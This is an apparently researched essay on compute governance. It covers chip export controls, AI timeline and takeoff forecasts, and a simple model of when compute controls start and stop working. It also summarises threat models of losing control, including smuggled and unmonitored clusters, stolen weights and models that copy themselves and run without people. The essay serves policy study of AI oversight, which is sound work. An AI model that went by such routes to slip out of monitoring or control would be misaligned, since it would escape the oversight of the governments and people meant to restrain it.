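# How the value of compute governance depends on AI timelines and takeoff speed

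## What compute governance is, and the forecasts it depends on

Compute governance means using control over artificial intelligence (AI) chips and data centers, which supply computing power ("compute"), to monitor, slow or steer AI development. Governments already do this on a modest scale. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese organizations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to notify the government of any model they trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, but his successor revoked it in January 2025. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) treats such measures as early steps and discusses much more ambitious ones, including an international registry of AI chips and a system in which several parties must agree before a risky training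 run can start.

Any estimate of what compute governance can achieve depends on forecasts about AI. A control that takes five years to build won't help with a dangerous system that arrives in two. Controls that rely on counting chips do little once developers need only a few of them. If AI goes from useful to overwhelming within months, regulators will have to do most of their work before they can observe the systems they are regulating.

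### Chips, clusters and what they compute

An AI chip is a high-end data center processor designed for the arithmetic that neural networks need. AI chips developed from graphics processing units (GPUs), which were made for drawing images and which researchers began using to train neural networks around 2010–2012. A cluster is a set of chips that works as a single system. The chips could in principle be in different places, but communication over long distances is inefficient, so developers usually keep them together in a data center, a building with enough power to run thousands of them. Computing work is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The size of a training run is the total FLOP it uses.

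AI compute has three uses, and rules that cover one may miss the others. Training compute produces a model, which learns by processing vast amounts of data and adjusting its internal numbers. Inference compute runs the finished model, such as when someone asks a chatbot a question. One training run takes far more compute than one answer, but companies serve so many answers that inference already took up most AI compute by early 2024, according to Sastry and colleagues. Researchers use experiment compute for trial runs to find better methods. These runs can be small and numerous, so a rule about single large training runs may not cover them.

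### Why compute, and for what

AI development needs compute, data, algorithms and skilled people. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and can be used by many parties at once, but a chip is a physical object, and whoever holds it keeps others from using it. Sastry and colleagues use this difference to derive four properties that make compute governable. It is detectable, because large-scale training takes thousands of chips in data centers that draw a lot of power. It is excludable, because a government or a seller can refuse someone a chip much more easily than an algorithm. It is quantifiable, because anyone with access can count chips and measure their operations per second, memory and connection speed. Finally, its supply chain is very concentrated, with a handful of companies (at some steps only one) designing the chips, building the machines that print them and running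 the factories.

Of the four, excludability has faced the hardest test. In late November 2026, Nvidia stopped shipping AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia after the US tightened restrictions meant to keep Chinese companies from using data centers abroad. Within a day or so, Bloomberg reported that Nvidia chips not approved for export to China were in at least two Chinese data centers linked to Megaspeed, a company now on a US blacklist (relayed in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire*, 2026). A government can evidently cut off whole countries and still fail to keep some chips out of the data centers it wants to exclude.

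Sastry and colleagues name three uses of this leverage. The first is visibility, which means knowing who is developing and running advanced AI. Reporting requirements such as the 10^26 notification rule serve this purpose, though no publicly known model had reached that size when they wrote. The second is allocation, which means influencing which systems get built, when and by whom. For example, a government or an alliance could buy a large reserve of compute and release or withhold it to change the overall pace of AI progress. The third is enforcement, which means ensuring that rules are followed. For example, a chip that can form fast connections with only a small number of other chips would prevent anyone from using it to build a huge training cluster. Such chips did not exist in 2024. They disagreed among themselves about which of these mechanisms would be desirable at all, and they warned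 of lost privacy and of too much power for whoever controls the chips.

They also acknowledged that this leverage may shrink. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a shorter companion piece by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, explains that as methods and hardware improve, a given capability takes less compute and money, which makes it harder to detect or prevent its development. They think how much this matters depends on whether the danger comes from reaching a fixed level of capability or from being ahead of everyone else. A few developers with enormous clusters will probably still build the most capable models, as long as more compute keeps improving performance, but more people can reach any fixed level every year.

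### The vocabulary of the forecasts

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that reduces the compute needed for a given capability. A new training method that reaches last year's result with a third of the operations is a threefold gain.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. For example, ten times the physical compute with algorithms three times as efficient gives thirty times the effective compute. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, points out that effective compute has to be defined relative to a measure of capability, because "three times as efficient" means reaching the same score on that measure with a third of the compute.

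In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates because AI improves AI software, while the stock of chips stays fixed. Whether this is possible depends a good deal on the compute available for experiments, since a million automated researchers might make little progress without chips to test their ideas on.

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of capability. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI then moves from one level to a much higher one. In the classic version, the starting point is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people in every area, and the endpoint is superintelligence, which far exceeds them. Ajeya Cotra, writing in Planned Obsolescence, finds both terms hard to pin down. She prefers to ask how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, would happen in each calendar year after AI automates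 science.

Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, defines takeoff speed as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. To estimate this time, one divides the difficulty gap, meaning how much more effective compute it takes to train the second AI than the first, by the growth rate of effective compute. In the slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* the median gap is about 3.5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and the growth rate is about 1.3 orders of magnitude a year, which gives roughly three years. An aggressive guess, with a gap of one order of magnitude and growth of two a year, gives six months, while a conservative guess, with a gap of eight and growth of half an order of magnitude a year, gives sixteen years. The result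 depends heavily on these two inputs, which nobody has measured directly. This simple model also leaves out data and any lag between developing a system and putting it to work.

### Four combinations

Timelines and takeoff speed are separate quantities, so a short timeline can come with either a fast or a slow takeoff. Cotra illustrates this with a scenario in which AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers by mid-2028. On the fast view, AI that improves its own software becomes vastly superhuman within months, and technologies that would have taken people centuries follow within days to months. On the slow view, the feedback loop also requires physical automation of everything that goes into AI, so it builds more gradually and outsiders see signs of it earlier.

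If takeoff instead starts in 2050, regulators will have had a quarter of a century to build controls. In a fast takeoff, though, they may not have seen the kind of system those controls are for beforehand, and they will have little time to correct mistakes once one exists. In a slow takeoff, they can watch such systems develop over a long period. Even then, the chips and methods of 2050 may differ so much from today's that rules from the 2020s fit them badly.

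People disagree about which combination of timelines and takeoff speed is safest, and about which timelines and takeoff speeds are likely to occur together. In OpenAI's 2023 strategy essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman wrote that many at the company thought short timelines with slow takeoff were the safest of the four combinations. Coordination seemed easier early on, and earlier AGI would mean a smaller compute overhang, the surplus of chips beyond what developers are using, which makes a sudden jump possible. Cotra, by contrast, expects slower takeoff to go with longer timelines to the first milestone. The two claims are compatible, because Altman was describing how delay affects the surplus of chips and Cotra was describing a world where progress is generally slower, but a policymaker who hears only one of them will draw the wrong lesson about delay.

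Even a "slow" takeoff would be fast by ordinary standards. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined slow takeoff in a 2018 essay as a world in which output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means world output grows about 19% a year, compared with the usual 3% or so. Christiano expected the gap between very powerful AI and incredibly powerful AI to last years, not months or decades. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous but still too steep to ski down safely.

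Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of fast takeoff, thinks even that is too gradual. In an exchange with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he expected world output to stay on trend until it ends abruptly, because regulation and slow adoption would keep weaker systems from moving the economy much. He also denied that a system with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the impact. Chimpanzees, he argued, have at least 95% of the human brain's design but far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. Christiano replied that AI's usefulness should rise more smoothly, because developers select AI systems for usefulness, whereas evolution never selected chimpanzees for it. The disagreement matters for regulation because, if Yudkowsky is right, no economic boom would alert governments beforehand.

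### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Different strategies make sense under short and long timelines. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends weighing both how probable each scenario is and how much a given strategy would achieve in it. At the end of 2026, informed people disagreed widely about these probabilities.

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) in April and May. It asked when most of the panel would agree that a commercially available system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system had to do so on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80%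 chance of this before 2100. Assuming it happens by then, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065, and the superforecasters' median was 2047. Without that assumption, the experts' chance by 2050 is closer to 40% than 50%.

The AI Futures Project expects advanced AI far sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive during 2027. Roughly, this means AI good enough that an AI company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will exist that is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and can automate all white-collar work. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The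 biggest influence was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, of how much AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic.

These dates have been moving quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his forecast for another milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. In August Kokotajlo still gave only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Under the group's most aggressive model, an acceleration as large as the one the group now infers from METR's work had less than a 4% chance, and its members could not say with confidence why the model was wrong. This is a reason both to take the new evidence seriously and to avoid relying on the exact year.

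Differences in definition explain only part of the gap between 2050 and 2027. The institute's milestone comes later partly because it requires a commercial product, a cost limit and a majority verdict, and its panel did not have to assume that there would be no slowdown. But the AI Futures Project gives a sizeable chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028, which is a higher bar than beating the 90th percentile at most tasks. Most of the gap looks like real disagreement. The panel answered before METR's estimate came out, and its short-range forecasts were already at risk of being too low. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks that take humans 3.4 hours, at an 80% success rate. A model reached 3.1 hours on May 8, while the survey was still open.

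The sceptics dispute how quickly AI will change society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give no year for any milestone. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organizational change will affect the pace of social transformation more than capabilities will. In the terms above, they expect a slow takeoff in AI's impact whatever happens to its capabilities. They also doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research, since expert reviewers in their first tests flatly rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. Narayanan (2026) makes an explicit exception in *What will be left for us to work on?*, where he holds that AI will behave like earlier general-purpose technologies unless there is some discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. Without one, Kapoor and colleagues expect highly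 capable models to remain widely available, so they look for safety more in making society resilient to misuse than in keeping AI out of particular hands.

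## When controls start to work and when they stop working

AI forecasts range from 2027 to past 2050, and chip policy is open to objection at both ends of that range. If dangerous AI is a year or two away, most of the chips that will matter are already in data centers or on order, and new factories won't change that. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and needed more than four years to start volume production there. If dangerous AI is decades away, China may have its own advanced chip industry by then, smugglers and cloud companies will have moved computing power to whoever pays most for it, and the countries that use AI best will gain most, whoever makes the chips. On this view, governments are starting a costly dispute over something that won't decide the outcome in either case.

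The objection lumps together policies that take effect at very different speeds. A ban on selling finished chips affects a rival's models after perhaps one to two and a half years, about when the rival would have installed the chips and trained on them. A ban on selling the machines that make chips takes longer to matter, because it limits factories that haven't been built yet, but its effect also lasts longer. Slow construction also helps the case for some controls. If nobody can build a new lead in chipmaking or close an existing one before about 2029, the pattern of supply stays fixed for several years, and rules about who may buy chips have time to work. This reply holds for the late 2020s and probably for much of the 2030s, but applying it to 2045 is mostly a guess.

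Whether a control starts working too late or stops working too early depends on several dates, which a simple model helps to keep separate.

### An illustrative model

The model is an illustration, not a forecast. It has three moving quantities:

- The requirement is the training compute that a given dangerous capability needs. It is R0 today, and better algorithms divide it by a every year, so after t years it is R0·a^(−t).
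- The largest training run anywhere uses F0 today and grows by a factor of f a year, to F0·f^t.
- The largest unmonitored cluster, one that no regulator or treaty partner tracks, can carry out a run of U0 today. Better chips raise this by a factor of g a year, to U0·g^t.

The date of first danger is when the largest run meets the requirement, F0·f^t = R0·a^(−t). Collecting the powers of t gives (a·f)^t = R0/F0, and taking logarithms gives

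t = ln(R0/F0) / (ln a + ln f).

Control ends when an unmonitored cluster can do the same job. The same steps give

t = ln(R0/U0) / (ln a + ln g).

For F0, 10^26 FLOP is a reasonable round number. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company used less than that to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. U0 comes from the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen of these Nvidia chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at 40% of their rated speed, they would perform about 10^23 operations in six months and take about five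 years to reach 10^24, above which the treaty would prohibit training altogether.

The growth factors here are a = 6, f = 4 and g = 1.4. The next three sections examine R0, a and g. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth of frontier training compute, f, at a factor of 5 a year. But the total power of AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of only 2.5 a year, so the largest runs can't keep up that pace indefinitely. We use f = 4 as a compromise. The choice matters little, because f = 5 brings first danger forward by only about three months even for a very demanding capability.

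| Compute needed today (R0) | First danger | Control ends | Usable period with a two-year lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^28 FLOP | 1.4 years | 5.4 years | 3.4 years |
| 10^30 FLOP | 2.9 years | 7.6 years | 5.6 years |
| 10^32 FLOP | 4.3 years | 9.7 years | 7.7 years |

Lead time is the time from the decision to adopt a control until it works on most of the relevant chips. The usable period runs from then until the control stops working. This example assumes that governments decide today and that the lead time is two years. If a dangerous system takes 10^32 FLOP to build, the control is ready more than two years before anyone can build it. If the system takes 10^28 FLOP, the control arrives about half a year after the leading developer could have built it, but there are still 3.4 years in which the control can stop others from doing so. Stopping others is worth a lot if the leader is a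 single careful company that keeps the system secure, but it may be worth almost nothing if the company publishes the model.

The gap between the two dates widens as the requirement rises, because the ratio of the largest run's compute to the unmonitored cluster's grows by a factor of nearly three each year. If both grew by a factor of 1.4 a year, the gap would be ln(F0/U0) / (ln a + ln g), or about 3.2 years, whatever the value of R0. The same formula gives the time today's frontier capability takes to reach a 16-chip cluster, since the requirement for that capability is F0.

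Within a day of Kaplan's disclosure, backslashN (2026) called the figure really bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute, and suspected that dangerous unmonitored compute might be close or already here (*backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong). In the model, a frontier of 10^26 instead of 10^27 gives such an agreement 3.2 years instead of 4.3, so it loses about a year but keeps most of its time. Vladimir Nesov also pointed out in a reply that the figure describes only "most" models, so the largest ones may have used more. But the calculation assumes a cap of 16 chips that nobody has adopted, let alone enforced. The worry is much better founded without such a cap, because if 1,600 chips could escape notice, they could reach today's frontier capability in about thirteen months.

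Tightening the cap is of limited help. Scher and colleagues note that if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the smallest cluster that inspectors must monitor shrinks at the same rate. To keep its safety margin constant, a regime that started with a threshold of 16 chips would have to lower it to a single chip after two and a half years, or after about a year and a half if the compute needed fell sixfold a year (a = 6). *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) makes the more general point that monitors may have to watch a growing amount of compute as dangerous work requires less of it.

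The assumption most likely to fail is that *a* stays constant. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) interprets METR's report on Anthropic as evidence that the company's overall progress is already at least twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much to the research. If algorithmic progress doubles in speed on the day of first danger, the requirement falls 36-fold a year instead of sixfold. For a capability that takes 10^28 FLOP today, control then ends after 3.6 years instead of 5.4, and a two-year lead time leaves about a year and a half of control.

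### How governments could lose the option to restrain AI

A falling requirement is one of many ways control could end. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) asks whether governments that later want to restrain AI will still be able to. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as do Scher and colleagues, and he has their treaty in mind, but he argues that a government that only wanted to slow or steer AI would need much the same machinery. He describes fifteen ways control could end. They fall into four groups, and most of them correspond to a term in the model.

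When hardware governance fails, the amount of unmonitored compute grows. Smuggled chips leave no records for investigators. A state that expects a ban may stockpile chips beforehand, and states with chips in military data centers may refuse to let rivals inspect them. Most AI computing power is still in a fairly small number of large data centers, which makes tracking easier for now. But a treaty can fail even if inspectors find 99% of the world's chips, because the danger depends on the absolute number they miss.

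The model describes the erosion of training thresholds best. Barnett cites estimates of algorithmic progress from threefold to sixtyfold a year. For a capability that takes 10^28 FLOP today, control would end after 8.0 years at the low figure and after 2.6 years at the high one. Distributed training, in which many small clusters work together on one model, would make U0 larger than an estimate based on any single cluster. A new paradigm could cut R0 suddenly, without the years of warning that steady progress gives. If governments respond by restricting research, the restrictions may fail, especially once AI can do the research.

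The model leaves out Barnett's third group, the creation of catastrophically dangerous models. He includes any system that can cause catastrophic harm directly, that can substantially help to build one that does, or that someone could modify into either. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. The weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, take up about a terabyte in the largest open models, and ordinary training already leaves copies on many machines. Nobody knows how to prove to a suspicious rival that every copy is gone. Once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, controls on training no longer suffice and governments have to watch inference as well, possibly on very small clusters. This makes the 10^28 case above less reassuring, because if a control misses the leading developer, later developers may no longer need to train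 anything.

The last group is political: dependence on AI, lobbying by AI companies, states that refuse inspections, weak deterrence, and geopolitical changes such as a war between the United States and China. These lengthen the lead time, perhaps indefinitely. Barnett sees some precedent for intrusive inspections in the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other monitor nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

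Barnett writes that many of these developments are irreversible, but he rates five of the 15 pathways as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult and four as reversible. The five cover continued algorithmic progress, new paradigms, and the development or release of dangerous models, including ones that can copy themselves and run without people. The reversible pathways include company influence and states' refusal of verification.

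Barnett also argues that no clear signal will mark the point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, or what a system will be able to do before someone trains it. The model supports this argument, because moving R0 from 10^28 to 10^32 shifts when control ends by more than four years, and no one can measure R0 until somebody has built the system. He concludes that governments should act early.

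Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about signals. Their report for the research organization RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommends that governments set triggers for rethinking their plans, such as AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or AI that carries out more than half of AI research. Such triggers are useful, but they have to go off at least one lead time before the control is needed. If first danger is 1.4 years away and the lead time is two years, the trigger should have gone off about seven months ago. A later trigger can still help a government decide when to use a control it has already built, but it can't do much if work on the control hasn't started.

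### What acting early costs

Barnett believes his recommendations would impose "relatively small costs today". *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) offers one argument for accepting those costs. Where AI is tightly connected to other systems, failures spread, so the harm from delay often multiplies, while the costs of early intervention often only add up. An extra round of safeguards after a worrying test has about the same cost whatever else the AI is connected to, but a failure in an AI system that helps run a power grid can bring down other systems too.

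The harm from early rules can also compound. Sarma and colleagues point to compliance costs that large companies bear more easily than startups, barriers to open models that concentrate power in a few laboratories, and abandoned research that can't be counted. They add that the argument from asymmetric costs, taken far enough, can justify almost any amount of precaution. If a 2027 rule reduces the industry to three companies, the industry won't quickly recover in 2032 just because the rule turned out to be unnecessary.

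So the answer depends on which early actions one means. Sarma and colleagues separate investments that are useful under nearly any timeline, such as technical expertise in government and the ability to evaluate AI systems, from strategies that make sense only under particular ones, such as aggressive near-term safety requirements. LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026), an essay by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, builds its program on the first kind. It calls for reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, testing capacity and legal definitions that regulators can update quickly, while avoiding overregulation in the short term. Winter and Bullock expect the burden on companies to be negligible and the main cost to fall on taxpayers. They want to start now because institutions take a long time to build, a reason close to Barnett's.

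Much of Barnett's list would fit that program. He wants governments to find out where existing chips are, fund research on monitoring them, require developers to report capabilities, and talk to China. His other proposals would impose heavier burdens. He wants governments to require new chips to report their location in order to function, restrict exports of chipmaking equipment, and limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers, who would rent computing power from large cloud companies instead. The limit on sales would make it harder for a university to build its own cluster and would bring the cloud companies more customers.

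Tracking chips and building inspection capacity are among the least burdensome measures, and they shorten the lead time and keep unmonitored clusters small. But they do not directly address the worst pathways, which are algorithmic progress, new paradigms and a company's decision to train a dangerous model. Barnett rates these developments almost impossible to reverse. Stopping them requires limits on training and research, which are much more burdensome. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would forgo beneficial AI, give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets through inspections, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and open some paths to authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think even a 10% chance of human extinction is intolerable. Someone who puts the risk far lower can still support the lighter measures, but these preserve only part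 of the option to stop dangerous AI development.

### Which timelines deserve the effort

Governments and funders can't prepare equally for every AI timeline. People who work on AI risk often argue that short timelines deserve extra effort because fewer people prepare for them and the danger of AI takeover is higher. Forethought tests this argument by comparing three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It compares only leverage, meaning how much an effort achieves in each scenario, and leaves out how likely each scenario is.

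For work against AI takeover, leverage is the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by the value of the future if no takeover happens. That value depends on the scenario, because a sudden takeoff in 2027 makes it easier for a handful of people to seize power, while a late one gives authoritarian governments more influence. Forethought gives two separate guesses, one from each author, that the future is worth 29% or 54% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, and it is worth much less in 2045 than in 2035. An effort therefore has to reduce risk by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points in the 2027 scenario to match a one-point reduction in the 2035 scenario. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well achieve this, whereas funders have more leverage closer to 2035, because organizations and new staff take time to put money to use. Forethought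 treats the numbers as tentative and concedes that the same estimates made on another day could have favored short timelines.

Forethought doesn't apply this to chips, but it extends to them fairly directly. For a compute control, lead time can matter more than every other factor. A monitoring mechanism that needs five years to reach most chips would not reduce risk in the 2027 scenario, however neglected that scenario is. Better enforcement of existing export rules, or reports on the largest clusters, could still matter in 2027, but both depend on officials who already know the subject. Research on secure chips and training for inspectors are good uses of money for the 2035 scenario. Controls on chipmaking equipment also affect China's chance of leading by 2035, which Forethought thinks depends partly on whether China can make its own advanced chips.

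The choice between quick and slow measures also depends on how likely each scenario is. Suppose a quick measure cuts takeover risk by one percentage point only in the 2027 scenario, and a slow one cuts it by the same amount only in the 2035 scenario. On Forethought's figures, the quick measure is the better use of effort only if the 2027 scenario is at least 1.3 to 1.5 times as likely as the 2035 scenario. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to surpass the best human researchers during 2027, so they would probably choose the quick measure. Most of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel would probably choose the slow one.

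## How much compute a dangerous capability needs

R0, the training compute that a dangerous capability needs today, strongly affects both when control ends and how many people a rule has to reach. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and perform about 10^23 FLOP in six months, and each tenfold increase in the requirement takes ten times the chips and money. A capability that needs 10^24 FLOP therefore takes 160 chips and $5 million, which a university or a mid-sized company could afford. One that needs 10^26 FLOP takes 16,000 chips and $500 million, and one that needs 10^28 FLOP takes 1.6 million chips and $50 billion. Even Anthropic spends less than that on compute in a year. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, 2026) puts its bill for the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion, or nearly $40 billion a year at that rate.

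A government can monitor a handful of companies with a million chips each, but it would struggle to monitor thousands of groups that own a few racks. Barnett thinks compute governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough for a dangerous capability. Requirements in between are also difficult to govern, because many chips are outside the best-known AI companies. Epoch AI estimates that the top frontier developers, including the AI labs within Google and Meta, use less than half of the world's AI compute, although their share may grow a lot within a few years.

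### Training, adapting and running a model

How much compute someone needs also depends on what already exists. A developer with no model to build on has to train one from scratch. Someone who has the weights of a capable model can run it as it is or adapt it, for instance by distillation (training it on a stronger model's answers).

As a rule of thumb, training a model takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word), and running it takes about two. In the thread that backslashN started, Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Opus 4 models have about 450 billion active weights (those used for any single token) and were trained on about 60 tokens per active weight, or 27 trillion in total. On those guesses, training took 6 × (4.5×10^11) × (2.7×10^13), or about 7×10^25 FLOP.

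| Task | Operations | Time on one H100 at 40% of its rated speed |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model from scratch | 7×10^25 | 5,800 years |
| Adapt it with 1 billion tokens of new examples | 3×10^21 | 11 weeks |
| Run it to write 10,000 tokens | 9×10^15 | 23 seconds |

Barnett's range of 10,000 to 100,000 chips for training fits this well, since 10,000 H100s would finish the run in seven months and 100,000 in three weeks.

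The number of chips needed to run the finished model depends more on memory than on arithmetic. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the largest open models, at about a terabyte, fit on 13 of them. That is just under the cap of 16 that Scher and colleagues propose for unmonitored clusters. Nesov assumes that the Opus models have eight times as many weights in total as they use at once. At one byte per weight, they would take up 3.6 terabytes and need 45 chips. Newer chips hold several times as much, and compression shrinks the weights further, so a cap on the number of chips alone, with no limit on memory, will allow larger and larger models.

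The compute needed to run a model also depends on how hard the task is. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, points out that some models now keep improving when they get far more compute per task than they ever used per task in training. A dozen chips may therefore be enough to run a model but not to get its best performance. Barnett finds this somewhat reassuring because, if a model becomes dangerous only with a great deal of compute per task, the danger may be confined to large clusters that inspectors already watch.

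Adapting an existing model can take very little compute. In early 2025 Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 worked solutions that a Google model had written. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, and the resulting model beat o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, on competition mathematics. But this kind of training needs a strong model to start from, because it mostly draws out abilities the model gained during pretraining, which takes far more compute.

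At the frontier, the later stages of training are much larger. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, describes charts that Kaplan published. In them, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. But they score 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability.

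The relevant threshold for any compute control is the least compute that its target needs to obtain the dangerous capability. A company with no model of its own needs around 10^26 FLOP to train one, while a thief with a copy of the weights needs a few dozen chips to run them.

### Estimates from the human brain

Forecasters can't measure a future system's compute requirement on an existing system, so they have looked for something to compare it with. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, usually called Bio Anchors, used the brain. It estimated the compute needed to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms, where "transformative" means roughly that the model changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors* counts six biological frameworks in Cotra's report.

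The lowest of Cotra's six estimates is the amount of computation a brain does in one human life. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, it performs 10^24 in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. The highest is the amount done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, which *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Scott Alexander, 2026) puts at 10^45, nearly all of it in nematodes. Most of the others estimate how much compute it would take to train a neural network about as powerful as a brain if it learned the way current networks do. Cotra took a weighted average of the six and compared it with a forecast of how much compute developers could afford each year. The middle of her range is around 10^35 FLOP, about a trillion times the compute used to train GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020.

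Tom Davidson's 2023 model kept a requirement of about that size, 10^35 or 10^36, for AI that can automate all cognitive tasks. It also accounted for AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. Alexander thinks both dates now look late, mainly because algorithmic progress has been much faster than either forecast assumed. With updated growth rates, Davidson's model gives 2030.

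We learn little from that correction about the compute requirement itself. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that estimating the compute AGI needs is the hard part, and that Kokotajlo, who praised Cotra's model, replaced its anchors with his own estimates. Alexander answers partly that the anchors matter less than they seem to. He argues that keeping only the anchor based on a human brain that can plan over hours to days barely changes the predicted dates, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out and this one is near the average.

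If the compute requirement has fallen three- to sixfold a year since 2020, the estimate of 10^35 would be about 10^32 with today's methods at the slower rate and 2×10^30 at the faster one. These figures are close to the two larger cases in the illustrative model, where a control with a two-year lead time is ready before anyone can build the system, or only slightly after. Davidson's median gap between this system and AI that can automate 20% of cognitive tasks is 3.5 orders of magnitude, so the less capable AI would need between 7×10^26 and 4×10^28.

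Lifland and colleagues must have a smaller requirement in mind for their Superhuman AI Researcher. In the model, effective compute for the largest run grows 24-fold a year, so R0 can't be much above 3×10^27 if that run is to be big enough by the end of 2027. For 2050, the same calculation gives about 10^58, far beyond even the evolution anchor. Forecasters who expect 2050 must therefore be assuming that growth will slow sharply or that something other than compute is missing, rather than that R0 is large.

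### A method that learns like a brain

All of this assumes that AI will go on learning roughly as it does now. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, thinks it won't. He expects that large language models will never reach superintelligence, and that a different kind of algorithm, closer to what the human cortex does, will reach it with "frighteningly little" training compute. He guesses that a single gaming card will be enough to run an AGI that thinks at human level and human speed, and also to train it from scratch, with a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022.

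Byrnes cites the brain as proof that such an algorithm exists. The cortex consists of about a hundred million similar units, and the instructions for building it have to fit in a fairly small genome. People invented farming, science and computers without any change in its design. In the earlier post *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes estimates that the brain's synapses carry 10^13 to 10^14 spikes per second, and he treats 10^14 FLOP per second as a very conservative upper bound on the compute AGI needs. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, performs 8.3×10^13 FLOP per second.

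Such a card performs about 2.6×10^21 operations in a year, roughly a fortieth of what 16 H100s do in six months. In the illustrative model, a capability that needed so little compute would already be beyond control at the start. Byrnes reaches much the same conclusion. He argues that once the method is known, tens of thousands of actors around the world could train a superintelligence, and that knowing where the giant data centers are and what code they run would help governments only marginally. He thinks the dangerous work is researchers trying out toy models and publishing what they find, and that regulation of this work is so unlikely that discussing it is a waste of time.

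Byrnes's and Cotra's estimates of the brain's speed differ by only a factor of ten. The difference between needing a gaming card and needing 10^35 FLOP comes from whether a machine can learn from about as much experience as a person gets or needs the enormous amounts of data that current networks do.

A commenter on the earlier post accepts the figure of 10^14 spikes a second but objects that these are very sparse operations, which graphics chips handle quite differently from brains. A gaming card reaches its rated speed on dense blocks of numbers, but when the numbers are scattered it spends much of its time fetching data, so the real requirement could be many cards.

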